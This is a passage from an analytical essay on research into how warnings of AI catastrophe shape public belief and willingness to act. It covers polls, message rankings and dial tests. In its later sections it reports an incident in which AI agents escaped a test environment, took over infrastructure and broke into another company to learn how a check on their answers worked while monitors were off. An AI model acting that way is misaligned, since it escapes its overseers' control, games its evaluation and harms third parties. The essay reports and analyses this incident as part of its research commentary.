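The difference between the two versions was very small, though, with a regression coefficient of 0.06. Since everyone read a story, the study cannot show how much of the overall rise the stories caused. Most of the stories were also about harms well short of extinction. The most compelling story, about an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only hypothetical one, so stories about future harms can be compelling too. But a story that makes extinction vivid by focusing on one victim leaves out most of what makes it different from an ordinary disaster.

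Later work suggests that people can feel closer to a risk without changing their minds much about policy. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), University of Michigan researchers had participants write a story, with an AI system's help, about their own lives under a particular policy future. The stories concerned science funding and satellite cybersecurity. Compared with a vignette, this made the two risks feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Attitudes shifted by 0.54 standard deviations on satellite policy but only 0.16 on science funding. The effect on attitudes to science funding was not statistically significant when compared with people who wrote about something unrelated.

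Most participants in these studies heard only one side. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) suggests that this matters. In this "casual little survey", AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested individual arguments on Americans. People's estimates of the risk tended to fall when the survey included counterarguments. The least persuasive argument was the appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners often use. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand were more persuasive than arguments about dangerous new agents. The survey was too informal to measure the size of these effects reliably, but a warning that only works when nobody replies will have little effect in political debate, where opponents do reply.

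### Do the changes last?

Suppose a woman puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, reads an article, and five minutes later puts it at 20 percent. She may have learned something from the article. Or she may be giving the idea extra weight only because she has just read about it, in which case her estimate could drift back within days. She may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly.

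People are most likely to give answers meant to please when they answer the same question twice, as they did in the Observatory's surveys and at Harvard. At Harvard, the speaker was also one of the researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, although the survey was anonymous. They also point out that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident, and they interpret this as evidence that beliefs really changed. But people who are just going along with a speaker can also report more confidence.

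Even with a control group, participants' wish to please the researchers can bias the results, because only those who read the warning can tell what it is meant to make them believe.

Some of the results look like general unease about AI. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, even though they did not mention such harms. In the May 2024 experiment, the article on AI's risks lowered trust in science as a whole by 0.22 points. Readers could have reached these views by reasoning from what they had read, but a passing mood would produce the same pattern.

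Research on other subjects suggests that much of an immediate effect can disappear. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI system initially shifted people's views by 12.9 percentage points. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the effect was 1.9 points, about 14 percent of its original size. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Observatory had not measured how long its own effects lasted, but cited earlier research in which a larger share, about half, persisted.

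Some changes in belief last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), conversations with an AI system reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and the reduction was still present two months later. Both studies used conversations with AI, so the format alone cannot explain why this effect lasted and the other mostly faded. Neither study involved warnings about AI, and a headline read once may be easier to forget than a conversation.

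The controlled tests of AI warnings described here all date from 2024 or earlier. Since then, many more people have used AI, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Campaigners have already begun to use that incident, which appears in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The older experiments cannot show how people would respond to a warning now. Even a lasting change in belief would not necessarily lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that effects on attitudes do not always match effects on behavior.

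### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics worry that talk of extinction is too effective, because it draws attention away from harms AI already causes. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosophical essay *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, adds that the distraction serves AI companies. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making. In 1953, tobacco executives agreed to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead point to a possible future catastrophe, which makes present harms seem small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

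Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events in government. Official documents from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, then praised the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

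Hoes and Gilardi tested one part of this objection. If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should be less concerned about immediate harms than the control group. The table shows the difference between the two groups, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and a dash means the article gives no figure.

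| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one result supports the objection. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The third, larger experiment found no such drop. But all of its participants were American, while half of those in the second were British, so an effect in the United Kingdom remains possible. Participants in the third experiment also continued to think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more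 likely to do so.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

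Her result does not answer Kayser-Bril's argument, which is mainly about politicians and journalists. Survey respondents can rate every harm as serious, but legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank AI's possible effects, which forces a choice, but the results they report in the article are ratings. In Entman's model of how frames spread, officials and journalists also adopt a frame before most of the public hears it, so their priorities could change while the public's worries stay the same. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

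The claim about institutions therefore needs its own evidence, and a sequence of events is not enough. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation for why investment in AI and talk of extinction grew together. ChatGPT attracted interest and money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about where it would lead. The same process could also have put extinction on von der Leyen's agenda without the industry planning it.

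According to the same analysis, warnings could still distract if they are very abstract, concern only systems that do not yet exist and explicitly play down current harms, and executives could divert attention from current harms by resisting regulation while offering to regulate themselves. Researchers could test for distraction by comparing how much attention parliaments and newspapers gave to discrimination or deepfakes before and after the warnings of 2023, but they would need to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT.

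A warning can also benefit a company and still be true. Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives more likely noticed the power of the extinction story than planned it in secret. The benefit to the industry probably depends less on the mention of extinction than on the proposed remedy. A company can easily accept a warning that calls for voluntary rules, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the same danger to argue for an international halt, which would stop that company's most valuable work.

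## Which harms make people willing to act?

Two studies have examined which of AI's harms make people most willing to act, such as by signing a petition or writing to a politician. Human extinction came last in both, but the top harms differed. Americans picked messages about jobs and children, while British participants responded most to AI's effect on the environment. The rankings are hard to compare because the studies measured different things.

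### The American ranking

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to take action. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 MaxDiff questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

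Each person therefore saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, counting repeats. Spread over 18 messages, that is about 3.3 views of each one per person, or roughly 3,500 views across the whole sample. The simplest way to score a message is:

(times picked best − times picked worst) ÷ times shown

Suppose a message appears 3,500 times, and people pick it as best 1,050 times and as worst 700 times. Its score is (1,050 − 700) ÷ 3,500, or +0.10. Scores can range from −1 to +1. If everyone clicked at random, every message would score close to zero. With this many choices, chance should move a score by only a few hundredths, so sample size is not the main problem.

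Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest.

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the result. It came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The inequality theme did best with people aged 25 to 34, and the weapons of mass destruction theme appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

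The scores in this test are relative, so a message with a low score may still have an effect. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", which means the 18 scores must average zero and some must fall below it, whether people found all the messages gripping or all of them dull. Without a comparison group, the scores also cannot show whether the extinction messages made people more willing to act. In Johanna's experiment, which did have a control group, articles about catastrophe increased support for a federal AI regulator.

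The average can also hide disagreement. If people pick one message as best 35 percent of the time and as worst 45 percent of the time, it scores −0.10. A bland message that people pick as best 5 percent of the time and as worst equally often scores zero, so it ranks higher. A campaign that wants a slogan that offends nobody should prefer the bland message, but one that wants a few thousand volunteers might do better with the first.

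With only three messages per theme, the effect of the theme is also hard to separate from the effect of the wording. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," scored so low that removing it raises the theme's average from below zero to about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length and concluded that the theme mattered more than the persuasive tactic. That may be right for jobs and children, whose messages did well with several tactics, and the children's messages had the most consistent scores. But a better writer might have found an extinction message that did much better than these three. The team had also argued, on other grounds, that extinction messages don't mobilize people, and someone who expects a theme to fail can easily write weaker messages for it without meaning to.

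### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, published the other ranking in March 2026. Its preregistered randomized trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. The group describes the results in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. The trial tested 11 arguments, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. The environmental argument was most strongly linked to willingness to act. Job losses, which people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower, and extinction came last.

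A secondary account of the trial gives index scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers set the strongest harm to 100 and scaled the others against it. A score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act to prevent extinction.

The secondary account does not describe how Social Change Lab calculated the index, but there are two likely ways to get a 14. The score could be a percentage of the strongest effect. If the environmental argument raised willingness to act by 0.50 points on a survey scale and the extinction argument raised it by 0.07, extinction would score 14. It would get the same score if the increases were 0.050 and 0.007, which would be too small to matter. The index could also be an average of several measures, each running from 0 for the weakest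 harm to 100 for the strongest. With two measures, extinction would score 14 if it scored 0 on one and 28 on the other. In that case, the extinction argument might have had no effect on willingness to act, or even a negative one. With either method, the index shows the order of the harms and their relative spacing, but not the size of any effect.

The trial also included a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of the participants signed. This is an advantage over the American test, since signing a petition is at least a small political act. But the overall figure does not show which arguments led people to sign. The signing rate could be the same among people who read about extinction and people who read about data centers.

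The trial was probably too small to rank all 11 arguments reliably by signatures. If each participant read one argument and the groups were equal, roughly 300 people read each. With about a quarter of them signing, the rates for two arguments would need to differ by around 7 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. There are also 55 possible pairs of arguments, so two or three gaps that large could easily appear by chance. A rating scale can detect smaller differences than a yes-or-no petition, so the top and bottom of the index are probably more reliable than the middle.

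Social Change Lab also has a stake in the subject. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the group's recent backers, and its founder worked with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. In Truthout, Social Change Lab used the trial to urge climate organizers and funders to fight data centers. Preregistration limits how much these preferences can influence the analysis, but the researchers still chose the arguments and wrote the texts.

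### Why the rankings differ

The table compares the harms for which at least one of the studies reported a clear position.

| Harm | American MaxDiff, October 2025 | British index, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not offered | 100 (first) |
| Jobs | First | 58 |
| Children | Second | No score reported |
| Relationships | Not a separate theme | 38 |
| Extinction | Last | 14 (last) |

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what each one tested. The American study had no environmental message, and the British trial apparently had no argument about children and AI companions, a subject that did well in the United States. The results that can be compared are in the same order, with jobs above extinction in both countries.

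Americans might have ranked the environment highly if it had been an option. In a preregistered 2025 experiment in the United States by the economist Abel Brodeur, messages about AI's environmental costs increased support for regulating AI and reduced support for subsidizing it. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. The experiment did not compare the environment with jobs or children, so it does not show where the environment would have ranked.

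National circumstances may explain some of the difference over jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that inflation and living costs in the United States made job losses feel more immediate there. According to Manifund, Social Change Lab had planned to test messages in both countries, with about 1,600 participants and eight versions of the experiment. Its trial was larger but covered only Britain. Neither study tested its messages in both countries, so the two rankings cannot show how much of the gap comes from national differences.

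The studies also set their participants different tasks. The American test asked people to predict which message would move them, which people are not very good at. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with Extinction Rebellion that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. It compared advertisements that urged people to come to local climate events with ones that politely invited them. The messages that worked were the opposite of those people had said would motivate them.

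Jobs may be an example of this. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about AI's effect on work but rarely connected it to politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Someone who thinks this way might well choose a message about jobs as the most compelling of four, then sign up for a course rather than sign a petition. That would explain why jobs came first in the American test but scored only 58 in the British trial, although neither study tested this explanation directly.

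Current events probably also affected both rankings. According to the secondary account of the British trial, participants wrote more angrily about child safety during the week when a scandal over sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok peaked. The rankings are therefore best read as measurements of one country at one time.

### Does anger lead to action?

Social Change Lab reports that anger, rather than fear or anxiety, was the emotion most closely associated with action. According to the secondary account, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Two other predictors in that account were a sense that the harm is happening now and concern for other people, especially those one feels responsible for.

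Anger is a plausible motive. People get angry when they think someone has done wrong, so anger usually has a target. A company that wants to use a town's water is an obvious one. An extinction that has not happened has a less obvious culprit, though campaigners do blame AI companies for the risk.

However, the researchers randomly assigned only the arguments, not the emotions. People who already distrust technology companies may be quicker both to get angry and to sign a petition, so making a calmer person angry would not necessarily make her sign. To find out, researchers would need to describe the same harm to everyone, giving some people a version that provokes anger and others a version that provokes fear, and then compare how many people in each group sign.

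Research on petitions gives some reason to doubt that anger makes people act. In McLaughlin's experiments (*Change is an emotional state of mind*, 2018), hostile petitions made readers both angrier and more anxious, but only the anxiety led to more petition-related action. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports that real petitions expressing moral outrage often spread widely without attracting more signatures. Leach, one of the researchers, suggests as a possible explanation that condemning an injustice may satisfy people enough that they no longer feel a need to sign.

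Research on climate change points to hope rather than anger. *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (The Stanford Daily, 2026) describes a test of 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans, in which positive messages did most to encourage collective action. Most Americans have heard about climate change for decades, so they may need hope more than another reason to be angry. AI is newer to them, and the same approach might not work. Still, this test was much larger than the British one, and its result is a good reason not to base a rule for campaigns on a correlation in one trial.

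### Why might extinction come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues blame three psychological barriers: avoidance of death, misjudgment of exponential growth and a lack of personal relevance. They conclude that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with it". This is a very strong claim, and they acknowledge that no experiment has shown any of these barriers at work in messages about AI. Extinction came last in both rankings, but neither measured why.

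The argument about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and that they respond by defending their self-esteem and existing worldview. They may therefore dismiss a message like "everyone dies". The evidence for the theory is weaker than it once looked. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues tried to reproduce a classic experiment in which people who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticized it. Across more than a dozen laboratories, they found no such effect, even when the laboratories followed advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory have disputed the analysis. The project also tested only one of the theory's predictions, so people might still avoid messages about death for some other reason.

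The American ranking does not fit this explanation well either. If reminders of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too, but they came third. The children's theme did very well even though it was also a painful reminder of death. People in the focus groups repeatedly linked it to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots.

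In the paper's Google search data, searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply when the news covered these deaths. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, apart from a peak in May 2023, when hundreds of experts signed a statement on the risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were also very low until August 2025, when Raine's death was in the news. This suggests that a specific event can interest people in regulation. The data are weaker evidence about extinction as a theme, because news of a death gives people something to look up, and there has been no comparable event for extinction.

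Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people underestimate exponential growth, in which something keeps doubling, and even well-educated people who know about this mistake continue to make it. This bias could make a story about rapidly improving AI seem far-fetched. But predictions of mass unemployment also depend on AI improving quickly, and job loss still made people most willing to act. The bias would also make people think the danger is distant or unlikely, so it does not explain why people who already say they fear extinction still fail to act. Researchers could test the bias's effect by teaching some participants how doubling works before they read the warning, then checking whether they are more willing to act than the others.

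The third barrier is more believable, but the supporting research is about memory. The "self-reference effect" is that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves, which doesn't show that they will only campaign about things that affect them personally. In the American test, people aged 65 and over were among those most engaged by messages about jobs, though most people that age have retired. Messages about children were the second choice of people without children. This looks more like concern for others, which Social Change Lab also linked to action. Personal experience of a harm doesn't seem to be necessary either, since the most compelling story in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* was the hypothetical one about a nerve agent.

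Trippenbach and colleagues address a possible counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed the aftermath of a nuclear war and which they credit with changing public opinion. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many older people remembered bombed cities. This reasonably defends the third barrier but undermines the first, since a film about nuclear war directly reminds people of death. If familiarity can overcome the fear of death, extinction warnings might become more persuasive once people have seen AI systems do something dangerous.

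A simpler possibility is that people may not know what they could do about extinction. Social Change Lab points out in Truthout that every data center needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, all of which elected officials can refuse. Residents who are angry about a data center can go to a local meeting about it, while people worried about superintelligence have no similar meeting to attend.

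Neither study can separate these explanations, because the same harms tend to have several advantages at once. A data center is being built now, in a particular place, by a named company, and people can stop it. Extinction by AI lies in the future, would happen everywhere, and has no agreed culprit or obvious local remedy. A better experiment would keep the subject the same and change one feature at a time. For example, everyone could read the same warning about extinction, but only half would also learn that their own representative was about to vote on a bill to prevent it. If that half acted much more, the problem would be the lack of something to do, and campaigners could fix that while still warning about extinction.

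### Would action on nearer harms reduce the larger danger?

The rankings are useful to people worried about extinction only if action on another harm also makes extinction less likely. Trippenbach and colleagues think it can. They argue that public anger over chatbot suicides could lead to mandatory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for companies and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually merged into one political cause.

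A campaign about suicides linked to chatbots might not give regulators wider powers. It could end with age limits or parental controls that satisfy the public, or provoke companies into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic. The comparison with environmental campaigns is also imperfect. Restricting one factory often helps both air quality and wildlife, but a safety test designed to catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm would not necessarily detect a system that could escape its developers' control. The two AI risks would mainly share the regulator itself, with its staff and its legal right to inspect a company's products.

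The British ranking makes this problem sharper. People who object to a data center's water use may be satisfied if the company changes its cooling system. Truthout describes such a case in Uruguay, where Google went ahead with a project after agreeing to make it smaller and stop using water for cooling. The campaigners won a real benefit for their water supply, but the agreement didn't cover what the computers would be used for.

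### After the incidents of 2026

Both studies predate the incidents that companies began to disclose in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Since then, loss of control has become less abstract, and some people have acted on it. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that weekly volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face incident. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

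The same report describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender in London who had never taken part in direct action. After a summer of growing alarm about the rogue agents and Coxon's warning, she joined another group, Pull the Plug, and helped disrupt a technology industry dinner. She said she wanted to show others that they "don't have to feel powerless". Her account fits the idea that people need something to do, and it suggests that alarm, like anger, can lead to action.

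These are small numbers from a campaign group with members in 17 countries, and they cannot show that extinction would now rank higher with the general public. The people who signed up may have been worried for years. But signing up takes more effort than choosing a message in a survey, and 681 people did so in the week of Coxon's warning, even though that kind of warning came last in both studies. The average participant may still care more about jobs or water, while a minority is willing to volunteer because of extinction risk. A repeat of either study could check for this by reporting how many people each message moved to volunteer, along with its average score.

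## What makes a catastrophic warning believable?

People are unlikely to act on a warning they find far-fetched. As Benford and Snow argued, a frame's credibility depends partly on real-world evidence and on who is speaking. Before 2026, campaigners who warned of an AI catastrophe had no large incident to point to. Many of the best-known people they cited ran AI companies, so they knew the technology well but were also building it.

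### Two rounds of dial tests

Engagious, an American message-testing company, tried an appeal to executives and then an appeal to events. In dial tests on July 28 and 29, 2026, and again on August 13 and 20, groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women reacted to a script arguing for AI safety rules.

In the July script, the reason to worry about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

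The comparison is weak evidence that the incident persuaded people. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the August groups may have been easier to convince from the start. The August script also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the poorly received claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The main change was to replace the executives with the incident, but if conservatives distrust Musk, Altman and Amodei, removing their names could have helped by itself.

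The report lists no sponsor and does not give the number of participants. Such group discussions are usually small. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), for example, describes six sessions with a total of 36 people. If Engagious's groups were about that size, each round had around 12 conservatives. If four of 12 found catastrophe plausible in July and eight of 12 did in August, the number would have doubled, but chance could produce a gap that large up to 15 percent of the time even if conservatives' views had not changed.

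Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which promised longer lives, more food and an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Participants believed little of it, and the company itself calls the arguments weak, so the participants may never have heard a strong reply to the safety script.

Even so, the result is plausible, because the appeal to expert opinion was also the least persuasive argument in AI Impacts' informal survey. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning a few thousand people to scripts that mention the executives, the incident, both or neither, and are otherwise identical.

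### What the incident can prove

The incident began in a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew about the break-in at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* reports that, in the weeks that followed, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had coordinated with one another and had taken over some of the company's infrastructure weeks before the hack.

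Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarizes their findings. The operation involved about 1,200 agents, which broke into Hugging Face to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. Monitoring software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it was not running during the tests.

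This attack is better evidence than an executive's forecast because it actually happened and outsiders examined it. The forum post *We should have focused on AI risk communication for public* argues that AI companies' statements about risk, including OpenAI's report on this attack, are strategic, meant to satisfy regulators and reassure partners. If so, OpenAI had more reason to play the attack down than to exaggerate it.

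However, the incident supports some warnings much better than others. It shows that AI agents can get out of a test and do harm nobody asked for, but not that they could kill everyone or that a company could not stop them. A skeptic could also point out that OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test and left the monitors off, so the remedy might be better security rather than a halt to AI development.

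Americans seem to make a similar distinction. In the October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that majorities of every partisan group saw a high risk of hacking. Forty percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. A true story about hacking may therefore get conservatives to listen without persuading them that the risk of extinction is high, as some campaigners want.

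The incident also had little visible effect on people's general view of AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times covers, the share who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, which could easily be chance. One reason may be that many people never heard the story, or heard it only as a brief item about an unfamiliar company. Engagious's participants, by contrast, heard a simple account written to explain why the incident mattered.

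### The order of the argument

Engagious recommends an argument in four steps:

1. Harms people already see, such as lost jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident, as a sign that a new kind of problem has begun.
3. Future dangers, starting with people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and ending with AI that threatens people by itself.
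4. Specific safeguards, such as government testing, reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

The idea is to earn trust by describing problems the audience recognizes, then use it to introduce less familiar ones. The order within the third step also makes sense, because even more Americans in CBS News' September poll worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own.

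One experiment gives some support for starting with a present harm. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to read short texts about AI and energy. The critical texts said that AI could use as much electricity as Ireland or Sweden. On a scale from −100 to 100, readers of the critical texts became 29 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on the environment and 10.5 points more pessimistic about its effect on humanity, which the texts did not discuss. Criticism of AI's electricity use can thus affect how people see AI as a whole, although the study did not then warn them of a catastrophe.

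The July dial tests suggest that describing present harms first is not enough to make a catastrophic warning believable. Engagious had planned that order from the beginning, and the need for a real incident came as a surprise. If the July script followed the plan, conservatives heard about familiar problems first and still did not find catastrophe plausible.

No group heard the steps in a different order, so the tests cannot show that this order is best. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against opening with extinction and cites the British trial in which extinction ranked last. However, that trial presented each harm separately, so it showed that extinction does poorly alone but did not test whether it does better as the third point than as the first.

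A four-step argument also needs an audience willing to listen to all of it. People in a focus group will, but a headline or placard has room for perhaps one step, so a campaigner has to choose which one to use.

The middle steps may be unnecessary for some goals. In July, Engagious's participants supported all six safeguards in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that wants incident reporting could therefore go straight from the first step to the remedy. Warning of catastrophe matters more for remedies that would otherwise seem excessive, such as a halt to development.

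### Science fiction

Films have given people a picture of AI out of control that they never had for other technologies. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center made this point to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, saying she could not remember a feature film about a sinister smartphone. In Benford and Snow's terms, a warning about rogue AI starts with some narrative fidelity because people already know the story. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, said of *The Terminator* that "People relate to that", according to the Los Angeles Times.

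After hearing about Hugging Face, Engagious's August groups brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious notes that its script had just mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which may have prompted these references.

The same familiarity makes the warning easy to dismiss, since everyone knows the films are made up. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives' claims rest more on images from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* argues more generally that fiction writers want to entertain, so their plots can neglect how technology and society really work, and people should be careful about applying them to real problems. Engagious responded to the objection by admitting the resemblance and then describing something that had actually happened. This approach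 is sensible, but nobody knows how much the admission itself contributed.

Film images alone do not seem to change opinion of AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil, 2021) showed some Americans pictures of menacing AIs from films, and showed others a virtual assistant, a personal robot or no picture. The pictures had no effect on support for AI, but people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. However, a still picture is a poor substitute for a full film, and the experiment came before ChatGPT. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, surveyed the same people more than once and found that watching science fiction was related to changes in support for AI only under certain conditions.

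Films can also give people the wrong idea of the danger. The machine in a film is often conscious and hostile, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how a test was graded. FrameWorks Institute tested several short definitions of AI. The two best helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them focus less on whether it is conscious. It is unclear how these definitions would affect people's response to a warning about loss of control. Some might conclude that a pattern detector cannot escape human control, while others might take the risk more seriously once they see that it does not require a conscious machine.

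### Does the messenger matter?

In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, half of the people who read about AI and energy saw the claims credited to a scientist, and the other half to a news article. The critical text lowered expectations of AI's environmental effect by 28 points when credited to the scientist and by 30 when credited to the news article. The source affected only one of the many outcomes measured, how much people preferred an AI-enabled refrigerator after reading a positive text. With so many comparisons, a single difference like this is likely due to chance. The paper also cites an earlier study of household heating, in which people responded to the content of the message regardless of its source.

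These results may not apply to warnings of catastrophe. Brodeur and colleagues changed only a few words between the two versions, and neither source was a named person or someone with an obvious stake. The claim that AI uses a lot of electricity is also easy to accept from anyone. Most people can't judge for themselves whether AI could escape human control, so they may depend more on who is speaking.

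AI executives are at an obvious disadvantage as messengers because they are building the technology they warn about. *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason*, an opinion piece in the conservative outlet The Blaze, compares their warnings to Russian roulette in which "the people loading the cylinder are asking to be trusted". This is one writer's view, but it would explain why the executives failed with conservatives in July. CARMA, a company that sells media analysis, found that chief executives made up almost half of the voices in coverage of AI but were among the least trusted. Academics were the most trusted. CARMA also concluded that Anthropic's safety message caught on only after Anthropic clashed with the US government over export controls and military AI. Benford and Snow would predict this, since Anthropic's conduct then matched its claims.

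People who distrust a company may still believe its executives when they admit something damaging about their own product, and liberals did find the July warnings fairly convincing. Academics do not automatically benefit from the prestige of science. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general.

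Employees who leave AI companies know the technology and have given up a job to speak. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that their resignations also count against the theory that talk of extinction is marketing. If companies wanted to spread the idea, he writes, they would not discourage their staff from discussing it. He quotes the Democratic pollster David Shor, who found that the salience of AI rose as much in one week around Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as in the previous year. Voters still ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues.

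The timing suggests that Coxon's warning made a difference, but it was not the only news. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Shor's figures cannot separate the effect of Coxon quitting and giving his warning from the effect of executives calling for a slowdown while staying in their jobs.

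No published experiment seems to have tested the same warning delivered by executives, former employees, clergy and parents. AI safety's current public speakers are a narrow group. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, and argues that the movement needs a broader base. Parents could help broaden it. A mother whose child came to harm after using a chatbot has more standing on that subject than any engineer, but her experience gives her no special knowledge of superintelligence. A former employee has more of that knowledge and less standing on harm to children, so a campaign that follows Engagious's four steps might do better with a different speaker for each.

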